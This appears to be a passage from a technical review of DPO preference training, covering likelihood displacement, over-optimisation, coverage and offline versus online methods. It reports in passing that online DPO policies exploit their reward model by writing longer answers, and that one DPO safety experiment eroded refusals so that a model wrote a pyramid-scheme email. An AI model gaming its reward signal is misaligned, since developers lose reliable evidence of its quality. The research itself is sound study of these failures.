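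Razin and colleagues object that the squeezing effect can't produce displacement on its own. For single-token responses, the side effects of raising the chosen token and lowering the rejected one cancel on all other tokens. If the hidden embedding stays fixed, only the chosen token's score rises and only the rejected token's falls, so the chosen token can't become less likely. This cancellation requires both tokens to follow the same text. In longer responses the preceding texts diverge, so the side effects no longer match, and Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the interaction is then more complicated. Squeezing is therefore distinct from displacement, though it probably contributes to it in long responses.

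Later work often treats likelihood displacement and the squeezing effect as the same phenomenon. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does so, and traces the phenomenon to directions where the loss curves sharply and the push against rejected responses grows fastest. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that handle both images and text. It attributes this to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from the chosen ones, because their gradients can stay large and noisy even when the loss is small.

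### The 3D-properties argument

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, attribute the decline to how the gradients change during training. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities and find that the gradient for the rejected response is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times as large as the gradient for the chosen one. As the rejected response becomes less likely, its gradient grows and the chosen response's gradient shrinks, so they conclude that DPO degenerates into suppressing rejected responses. The chosen response's probability then falls too, because the two responses often share tokens.

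One experiment used a toy network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses first became more likely and then less likely, while the two unseen responses gained probability.

The gradient argument depends on the choice of variable. The formula for DPO's gradient shows that the gradients with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities are always equal in size. Yan and colleagues say that reward models avoid the problem because the gradients for their two scores are balanced, but DPO's gradients for the two implicit rewards are balanced in the same way. A more important difference is that a reward model can lower both scores without raising any others, whereas a policy that lowers both probabilities has to raise the probability of some other response.

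Their results on real models are mixed. They trained Baichuan2 on maths problems and measured how often GPT-4 gave its answers full marks, averaged over two test sets.

| Source of the responses | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both from the model itself | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Chosen from elsewhere, rejected from the model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
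| Chosen from the model, rejected from elsewhere | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both from elsewhere | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The probability of the rejected responses fell most slowly when both responses came from the model, which fits the theory. Rejected responses from other sources clearly harmed the smaller model but not the larger one. DPO still improved the larger model when both responses in every pair came from other sources.

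### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that displacement can be dangerous. They trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, but the training made the models refuse less often. The models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, and the training used about 370 prompts from the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the preferred one.

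After one epoch of DPO with β = 0.1, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. In one example, Llama had written two refusals to a request for an email promoting a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair resembles training a model to prefer "No" to "Never". The pair contains no information about whether to refuse, and what the two refusals have in common cancels out. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs with no refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

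The responses came from the models themselves, so sampling responses from the policy doesn't always prevent displacement. This result also limits Ren and Sutherland's explanation, which attributes the worst damage to lowering the probability of text that the policy was unlikely to write.

The team then compared three ways of preventing the fall: adding an SFT term to the loss, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and replacing the data with human-labelled pairs from other models, each with one refusal and one compliant answer.

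| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | large fall |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no fall |

Filtering produced more refusals than the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability, presumably to other refusals. A fall in the chosen responses' log-probability is therefore a poor measure of harm, and a developer has to look at what the model writes.

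The experiment used small models, few prompts and a high learning rate of 0.000005, ten times Zephyr's peak rate. The filtered dataset had fewer than 20 pairs, and the benefit disappeared when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15% of the original pairs. They don't claim that DPO usually has this effect, and they point out that many developers have used it successfully.

### When a fall is harmless

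Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that some fall is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If this works well, the chosen responses look like samples from the reference model, and the average of their log ratios is approximately

E[ log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) ] ≈ −KL( π_ref ‖ π )

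The average therefore starts at zero and must become negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. SFT has already made these responses about as likely as they can be on average, so the policy can only make better responses more likely by making some of these less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues tested Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts. They plotted win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against the fall in the implicit reward of held-out chosen responses. Win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, and declined only after the fall passed a certain size. They follow a similar pattern as KL divergence increases. The researchers conclude that falling likelihoods aren't necessarily a problem and are even needed for improvement.

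The fall in the probability of chosen responses is "necessary" only if the reference model has learned the distribution of those responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) omits this condition when it summarises the literature as having shown that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. In the refusal experiment, neither model had been through SFT on the human-labelled responses, and DPO made those responses more likely. The argument also doesn't explain why chosen responses lose probability in models that had no SFT, as they did in the single-token tests. Because it concerns an average over many responses, it can't show that the fall for any particular prompt is harmless.

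Whether displacement does harm depends mostly on how many good answers a prompt has. A request for a summary or a workout plan has many acceptable answers, so a model that becomes less likely to write one of them will probably write another. This may be why chat models such as Zephyr improve under DPO. Most maths problems have few correct answers, so probability lost by a correct solution is likely to go to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is one reason several teams found that DPO lowered scores on maths and reasoning tests. In safety training, there are many ways to refuse a request, but a dataset full of pairs of refusals can move probability away from all of them at once.

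### Changing the loss

Most proposed repairs change the loss so that a fall in the chosen response's probability carries a cost. DPO-Positive, the method from *Smaug*, subtracts a penalty from the reward margin when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. With r_w and r_l for the two implicit rewards, the loss is

L = −log σ( r_w − r_l − βλ max(0, log( π_ref(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x) )) )

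where λ sets the size of the penalty. The chosen response can still fall, but this reduces the loss only if the rejected response falls more than 1 + λ times as far.

A simpler repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen response:

L = L_DPO − λ log π(y_w|x)

Razin and colleagues proved that this term always pushes the chosen response's probability up when the dataset has one pair. Whether it outweighs DPO's effect depends on λ, which they had to tune separately for each model, settling on 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

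Yan and colleagues proposed Flex-DPO, which uses a smaller β for the rejected response than for the chosen one, so a given fall in the rejected response's log-probability adds less to the margin.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, replace the margin altogether. They argue that DPO favours lowering the rejected response because it is the easier task. Almost any other token will do as a replacement, whereas raising a specific correct answer requires the model to work out which tokens belong in it. Balanced preference optimisation (BPO) therefore uses the smaller of two quantities:

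min( r_w, −α r_l )

Here α is a setting between 0 and 1. A large fall in the rejected response's likelihood can't make up for a fall in the chosen one's, because only the smaller quantity counts. Each update changes whichever response is further behind.

The table shows how the losses differ on the pair from the worked example, with λ = 1 for DPO-Positive, λ = 0.1 for the SFT term, β = 0.08 for the rejected response in Flex-DPO and α = 0.3 for BPO.

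| Loss | Log-probabilities −48 and −53 | Log-probabilities −60 and −65 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.313 | 0.693 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 5.113 | 6.313 |
| Flex-DPO | 0.359 | 0.437 |
| BPO | 0.598 | 1.313 |

All four alternatives prefer the outcome in which the chosen response gains. Flex-DPO does so only slightly at this setting.

Sun and colleagues compared DPO, DPO-Positive and BPO on five sets of maths problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model. The base model scored 35.0% on average. DPO raised this to 41.0%, DPO-Positive to 44.9% and BPO to 46.7%. BPO scored 5.7 points higher than DPO, and the 11.7-point gain in the paper's abstract is over the base model.

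Even the smaller gain should be treated with caution. The average gives equal weight to each set, and one of them, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. BPO solved nine of these and DPO solved two, which accounts for 4.7 points of the 5.7-point gain. BPO's score of 46.7% also matches the result for a version that uses SLiC's hinge loss. With DPO's logistic loss, BPO scored 44.5%, slightly below DPO-Positive. A model that another team trained with SFT alone scored 44.4%, so preventing displacement may have done little more than bring DPO up to the level of SFT. BPO did beat DPO on all four models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 28.9% with BPO and 18.8% with DPO.

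### Changing the data or the optimiser

Filtering by CHES score removes the pairs that cause the most displacement without changing the loss. It needs only one pass through the dataset before training. The evidence for it comes from the refusal experiment, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether it would improve general instruction following.

Ren and Sutherland run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before training with DPO as usual, so the rejected responses are more likely when DPO starts to lower their probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as making the rejected responses more like the model's own. Before DPO, this model won only 47% of comparisons with a model given ordinary SFT, which is unsurprising, since it had learned to imitate worse answers. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with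 Claude. After six epochs the figures were 67% and 54%, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space* changes the optimiser instead. It adapts a method that steers training towards parameter values where small changes hardly affect the loss, and its theory predicts that this reduces squeezing.

Several of these repairs weaken the push against rejected responses, and weakening it too much can hurt performance. In a poetry-writing task, Yan and colleagues set Flex-DPO's β for chosen responses to 0.1 and found that results got worse when the β for rejected responses fell below about 0.08. They think the method then becomes similar to SFT and generalises less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) supports this concern. It separates the two halves of DPO's loss and finds that the push against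 rejected responses has little visible effect on prompts like those in the training data, but later in training it shapes the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. This may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

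## Training on a fixed set of responses

Overfitting shows up as a rising loss on held-out pairs, but over-optimisation, a decline in the quality of the policy's outputs, can happen while that loss is still falling. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that stopping DPO at the lowest held-out loss selected a worse checkpoint than others from the same run.

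During DPO the policy drifts towards text unlike the responses in the training pairs, and the loss never measures how good that text is. Testing on held-out pairs may not reveal the problem, because they contain the same kind of responses as the training pairs. In ordinary RLHF the policy writes new responses throughout training, so the reward model can give a bad habit low scores soon after it appears. RLHF also over-optimises, but largely because the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

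### What the stored pairs leave open

Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example in their study of over-optimisation, in which two raters disagree about whether response A or B is better and nobody rates a third response, C. The loss is −log σ(m) − log σ(−m), where m is the reward margin between A and B, and it is lowest when m is zero. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that keeps them equal is optimal. It could produce A and B 49.9% of the time each, or produce them 0.1% of the time each and C 99.8% of the time. The optimal margin is finite, so overfitting to the labels isn't the cause, and IPO has the same problem.

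Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy RLHF can reach with a reward model trained on the same pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't reach some of the policies that do. Suppose the reference model writes A half the time, B half the time and never C, and the only label marks A as better than B. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss. RLHF can't produce this policy, because the best policy under RLHF gives zero probability to anything the reference model never writes.

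In a test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response outside the training data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO avoided them because its KL penalty applies to the responses that the policy generates.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a toy version of text generation, in which a small recurrent network picks one of three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on three sequences and then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs spread this probability differently, as one would expect if many policies have the same loss.

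### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the responses in a dataset represent those that a policy might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it to explain why DPO and RLHF can end up with different policies. They assume that the stored responses come from the reference model. Global coverage then means that some constant C satisfies

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

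for every prompt, every response and every possible policy π. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, each method falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to C√ε, where C is the global coverage constant for DPO and the local one for RLHF. The local constant is never larger and can be much smaller. The difference comes from the KL penalty, which keeps RLHF's policy within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference model if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. Bounded scores are a realistic assumption for RLHF because developers routinely clip or normalise them, but DPO's implicit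 reward has no natural bound.

In their counterexample, a small error in the rewards leads DPO to give probability to a response that the reference model never writes. Suppose the reference model again writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and that A and B are equally good, so the reference model is already the best policy. If DPO underestimates both rewards by 0.01, with β = 0.1, it gives A and B a probability of 0.5 × e^(−0.1) = 0.452 each, and the remaining 0.095 goes to C. This makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. In RLHF, lowering both rewards by 0.01 changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters and C's probability stays at zero. Unlike the example from Xu and colleagues, this one doesn't need a preference that looks certain.

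A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but the global constant can still be enormous. In the worked example, the chosen response had a reference log-probability of −50. A policy that always wrote this response would have a ratio of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Local coverage can exclude such a policy, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant may also grow exponentially. The theory is therefore better at explaining why RLHF has an advantage than at predicting its size.

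Generalisation can make up for some missing coverage. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, three responses lie along a line in the policy's feature space, and the best one, at the far end, is missing from the data. If the middle response is labelled as better than the worst one, DPO shifts probability along the line towards the best response. The probabilities might go from a third each to 0.09 for the worst response, 0.24 for the middle one and 0.67 for the best. The policy has improved even though both responses in the data have become less likely. The same mechanism makes the policy worse if the unseen response at the end of the line is a bad one.

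### How win rates rise and fall

Rafailov and colleagues measured over-optimisation in the same Pythia experiments that showed falling likelihoods. They put all three models through SFT, then trained them for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out Reddit posts with those in the dataset.

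For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Most runs with a weak KL constraint did best after 25% of the epoch. After that, their win rates fell while the KL divergence kept growing. The decline began before any pair was repeated, so repeated exposure to the same labels can't explain it.

IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC, and ended closer to the reference model at the same β. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO.

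To describe the hump, the team borrowed a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to reward scores in ordinary RLHF. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, it is

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where R is the win rate here and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The first term makes quality rise with distance, and the second eventually pulls it down. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a were three times b, for instance, the peak would come at d = 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55.

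The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The experiments therefore support a curve that rises and then falls more strongly than they support this particular formula. The constants also vary with the set-up, so a developer has to test several checkpoints before using the curve to locate the peak.

Longer answers account for part of the problem. DPO tends to exaggerate the preference for length in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues found that small models and models kept close to the reference model relied most on length. A version of DPO that penalises length still over-optimised, and it did worse than ordinary DPO when the model stayed close to the reference.

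The pattern also appears beyond summaries and Pythia. Rafailov and colleagues saw it in Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data. In 2026, Barla and colleagues found that DPO's win rate against the starting model rose and then dropped on every base model they tried, most of which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The drop began after a few epochs rather than a quarter of one, so there is no single safe stopping point.

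### Offline against online training

Offline methods such as DPO train only on stored responses, while online methods such as PPO train on fresh responses from the current policy. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with a carefully tuned version of PPO, and PPO did better on most measures. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won 42% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogue data and DPO's won 30%, with the rest tied.

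The difference was larger on a safety dataset called SafeRLHF. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, gave safe answers 55.4% of the time after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. An extra round of SFT on safe responses from the dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%, but made the answers somewhat less helpful. Much of DPO's shortfall therefore came from a mismatch between the starting model and the stored responses, and from the choice of pairs.

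DPO did worst at programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. For each problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs and could submit ten of them. The DPO model produced many meaningless fragments of code. Likelihood displacement may have contributed, since programming problems, like maths problems, have few correct answers.

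PPO's success depended on extensive tuning. With a small batch size and without normalising its reward signal, it solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, compared with 38.6% for SFT alone. The final version solved 44.4%. A team without the time to tune PPO might reasonably have preferred DPO.

PPO and DPO also differ in their loss functions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fresh responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed this difference by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. They relabelled four preference datasets with an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model that stood in for human judgement. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. The online policy trained on its own responses, ranked by a smaller preference model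 trained on the same labels. The online policy therefore had no extra information about the golden model's preferences.

Online training generally achieved higher win rates than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best policies were better on all four datasets. The team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which should have favoured offline training. They then tested five explanations for the gap.

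| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied responses | Train offline on every response from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena, a dataset of chatbot comparisons |
| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| The policy judges pairs less accurately than a preference model does | Compare accuracy with win rate | The policy was less accurate, but accuracy hardly predicted win rate |
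| A loss that contrasts two responses is at fault | Use SFT on the better response in each pair | The gap remained, except on Chat Arena |
| The policy is too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million | The gap narrowed slowly, with unclear results on Chat Arena |

The first result seems to contradict Song and colleagues because the two teams mean different things by coverage. Tang and colleagues gave the offline policy the same finite set of responses that the online policy had seen. That set falls far short of global coverage, and the offline policy still received no feedback on its own responses. With the data in its original order, offline training reproduces the online run exactly, because each batch consists of responses that the policy would have written at that point. Heavy shuffling did harm but light shuffling did not, so the responses need to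 be recent but not perfectly up to date.

Data close to the starting policy did help. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better than pairs in which both responses came from later, stronger policies. Apart from the test with SFT, all of this evidence comes from experiments with the IPO loss. The policies were all T5 models, most of them with 770 million parameters, and the golden model was the only judge. The team expected DPO to behave similarly but didn't test it.

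### Better responses or a wider gap?

When a developer has to train on stored responses, the results depend on which responses are stored. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the preferred response in each pair matters most. Under the delta learning hypothesis, the gap in quality is enough, so two weak responses can improve a stronger model if one is clearly better than the other.

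Pan and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had been through SFT only. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained on different combinations of them. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2 and are corrected for length.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
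| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response from low quality to the best added 10.7 points, while replacing a good rejected response with the worst one added only 2.9. Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so a second set of tests separated these effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant, whereas a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

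These figures don't refute the delta learning hypothesis, because training on pairs of low and worst responses still doubled the starting model's win rate. But "low" is only a rank among the five responses, many of which came from other capable models, so the low-ranked ones may still have been better than what the starting model would write. A proper test needs chosen responses worse than the starting model's own.

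Pan and colleagues' theory also leaves room for the rival view. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

They conclude that a model can't be expected to write much better responses than the chosen ones. But the formula depends on a ratio, which can favour good responses even if both sources seldom produce them. Suppose that responses are bad, mediocre or good and that β = 1:

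| | Bad | Mediocre | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Source of chosen responses | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Source of rejected responses | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Policy after ideal DPO | 9% | 40% | 51% |

Imitating the chosen responses would reduce the model's share of good responses from 40% to 10%, while DPO would raise it to 51%. The calculation assumes perfect coverage and unlimited data, so it shows only that DPO can in principle improve a model using weak responses that differ in quality.

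One of Pan and colleagues' own experiments suggests how to reconcile the two views. They kept the best responses as the chosen ones and used the current policy to write the rejected ones. They proved that, for small β, this is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty. It reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same chosen responses. Most of the benefit in their data could therefore have come from imitating better responses. When the chosen responses are no better than the model's own, imitation helps little, and any improvement has to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

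High-quality responses also can't make up for being unlike the policy's own. Tang and colleagues' offline policy gained little from response pairs written by a much better model. Pan and colleagues got their highest win rate, 39.4%, after making 10% of the data on-policy, but the same change raised the win rate by only 1.9 points when the chosen responses were poor.

### Refreshing the responses

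The most direct remedy is to train on new responses from the policy. In iterative DPO, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, a reward model or another judge picks the chosen and rejected ones, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs. The updated policy then generates the next set of responses. Online DPO generates new responses at every training step.

Xu and colleagues had mixed results with iterative DPO. On SafeRLHF, the share of safe answers rose from 86.7% after one round to 99.9% after four, matching PPO, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's. On CodeContests, iterative DPO solved 3.2% of the problems, more than ordinary DPO but far fewer than SFT. For APPS, the team used stored solutions as the chosen responses whenever the model failed to write a correct program, so these pairs were only partly on-policy.

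Later results from Meta are more favourable. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the responses. Offline DPO never updated the copy, online DPO updated it after every step, and semi-online DPO updated it after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular online reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

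For maths, a program checked the answers. For general instructions, a reward model scored several responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preference pair. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 benchmark and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.3% |
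| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9% | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | not tested | 60.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% |

The offline responses came from the model itself, so they were on-policy when training began. The gap between offline and online DPO therefore reflects how far the policy moved from those responses during training. Occasional updates closed the gap, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. Online DPO also matched GRPO, so much of the weakness attributed to DPO in earlier comparisons probably came from its stored data rather than its loss.

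Fresh responses also seem to reduce likelihood displacement. Adding an SFT term to online or semi-online DPO didn't help in the maths experiments, and Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the chosen responses losing little probability even without it.

Online DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly, and updating every 100 steps was too unstable for general instructions, where 32 steps covered all the prompts. In the maths runs, the policy's token choices became much less varied. In runs with the reward model, responses grew longer because it gave longer responses higher scores. Training on general instructions alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Online DPO thus brings back a weakness of RLHF, in which the policy learns to exploit whatever scores its responses. The experiments used a single starting model, so it is unclear how far the results depend on it.

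### Repairs that need no new labels

Song and colleagues proposed a cheaper compromise called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It keeps the stored pairs for the DPO loss but also samples responses from the current policy to estimate how far it has moved:

L = L_DPO + λ KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The new responses do not need labels, because they are used only to penalise the policy for generating text to which the reference model assigns low probability. DPO lacks this penalty outside its dataset.

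On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4% under DPO to 50.5%, and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 28.4% and HyPO 30.7%. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summaries. Staying near the reference model also limits what the policy can learn, because the KL penalty doesn't indicate which new responses are good.

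Barla and colleagues' method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), generates no responses during training. It splits the dataset into several parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. When the user enters a prompt, PEPO favours responses that have a high probability under all the policies. In simplified form, it takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each response, then rescales these values to sum to one. If one policy overrates a response by accident, the others are unlikely to overrate it too.

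The method comes with a guarantee that needs much less coverage than DPO. To compete with a particular good policy π*, it requires data that cover only the responses π* would write. For a single prompt, the relevant quantity is

C* = Σ π*(y)² / π_data(y)

where π_data is the distribution that produced the stored responses. If π* always writes a response that makes up 10% of the data, C* is 10. The corresponding quantity for DPO takes the worst case over all policies, so a bad response that makes up 0.01% of the data is enough to raise it to at least 10,000. Earlier offline methods with similar guarantees required the developer to know π_data, at least approximately. This is rarely possible for datasets such as UltraFeedback, which include responses from proprietary models.

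The guarantee has little bearing on real language models. It applies to policies that treat every prompt and response separately, and the bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible responses. Even with one prompt and ten responses, the guarantee would require 25 policies to hold with 90% confidence, whereas the experiments mostly used two or three. The larger experiments also combined the policies token by token, which only approximates the method in the proof.

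PEPO nevertheless worked well in practice. Its win rates rose and then levelled off, whereas DPO's fell. At each method's best epoch, PEPO beat the starting Mistral 7B model in 87.2% of comparisons, against 82.8% for χ²PO, an earlier method with a guarantee, and 72.4% for DPO with an SFT term. However, PEPO generates text more slowly, because several policies have to evaluate each token. It also doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further, so it suits only the last stage of training.

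### When offline training is still worth it

Offline DPO remains attractive when generating new responses takes a lot of compute. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 to generate responses, a modest addition for a model that writes short answers. By contrast, a research agent may search for and read many documents before it writes a report, so every new response requires a long run, and judging the report takes further work. A developer can avoid most of this work by collecting the runs once and training on them offline. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest semi-online training as a compromise for agents, since the policy can continue to learn from finished runs while others are in progress.

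## Why training metrics do not predict side-by-side results

Developers watch the loss, the reward accuracy and the reward margin during DPO training because these take almost no extra computation. None of them reliably predicts whether people will prefer the model's answers. Most published win rates come from judge models, whose judgements differ from those of human raters. Criticism of DPO often conflates this with the first problem, but they are separate, and fixing one wouldn't fix the other.

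### A lower loss with a lower win rate

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, and the dataset contains only the pair in which A beats B. The better response always wins a comparison, and identical responses get half a win each.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 | 50% |
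| New policy | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.585 | 17% |

The new policy writes response A 10% of the time, B 1% and C, the worst of the three, 89%. Because it is ten times as likely to write A as B, the reward margin is 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23, the loss falls and reward accuracy is 100%. But against the reference model's responses, A wins 80% of comparisons, B 40% and C 10%, so the policy's win rate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.01 × 40% + 0.89 × 10%, or about 17%.

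Every policy that makes response A ten times as likely as response B has a DPO loss of 0.585, regardless of how often it produces response C. The win rate, however, falls from 76% for a policy that never produces C to barely above 10% for one that produces almost nothing else.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) defines an objective as having win-rate correspondence if every improvement in the objective also improves the win rate, and proves that DPO lacks this property.

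Zhang and Ranganath ask which evaluations preference data can justify. If a model always writes one response and its opponent always writes another, the model's score should rise with the probability that people prefer its response. The score should also weight each prompt and response by how often it occurs. They prove that the only scores meeting both requirements are win rates and variants that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy fail because they weight responses by their frequency in the dataset, and the model may hardly ever write those responses. The proof concerns only preference data, and raters can prefer a false answer, so a developer who cares about accuracy or safety has to measure them separately.

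DPO lacks win-rate correspondence for two reasons. First, it trains on a fixed dataset, as in the example with A, B and C. Second, its loss measures how accurately the implicit rewards predict people's preferences rather than how good the policy's responses are. The second problem would remain even if the policy generated new responses throughout training and the true preference probabilities were known.

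Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they must then prefer A to C 93% of the time. Each side-by-side comparison is between a newly sampled response from the policy and one from the reference model, and β is 1. Policies P and Q come from Zhang and Ranganath, and policy R shows that the mismatch between training metrics and side-by-side results can be larger.

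| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.693 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Policy P | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.588 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Policy Q | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.638 | 70.8% | 0.86 |
| Policy R | 80% | 1% | 19% | 0.631 | 78.0% | 1.48 |

P has the lowest loss and the lowest win rate of the three policies. It is also further from the reference model than Q is, so its lower loss doesn't reflect a better trade-off between quality and closeness to that model. R writes the best response most often, but its implicit rewards overstate how often people prefer A to B (99.8% of the time, when the true figure is 90%), which raises its loss.

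Under the assumptions of the original derivation, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is also optimal for the RLHF objective. Developers never reach that policy, though, and have to choose among imperfect ones, for which a lower loss does not guarantee a higher win rate.

### What the experiments found

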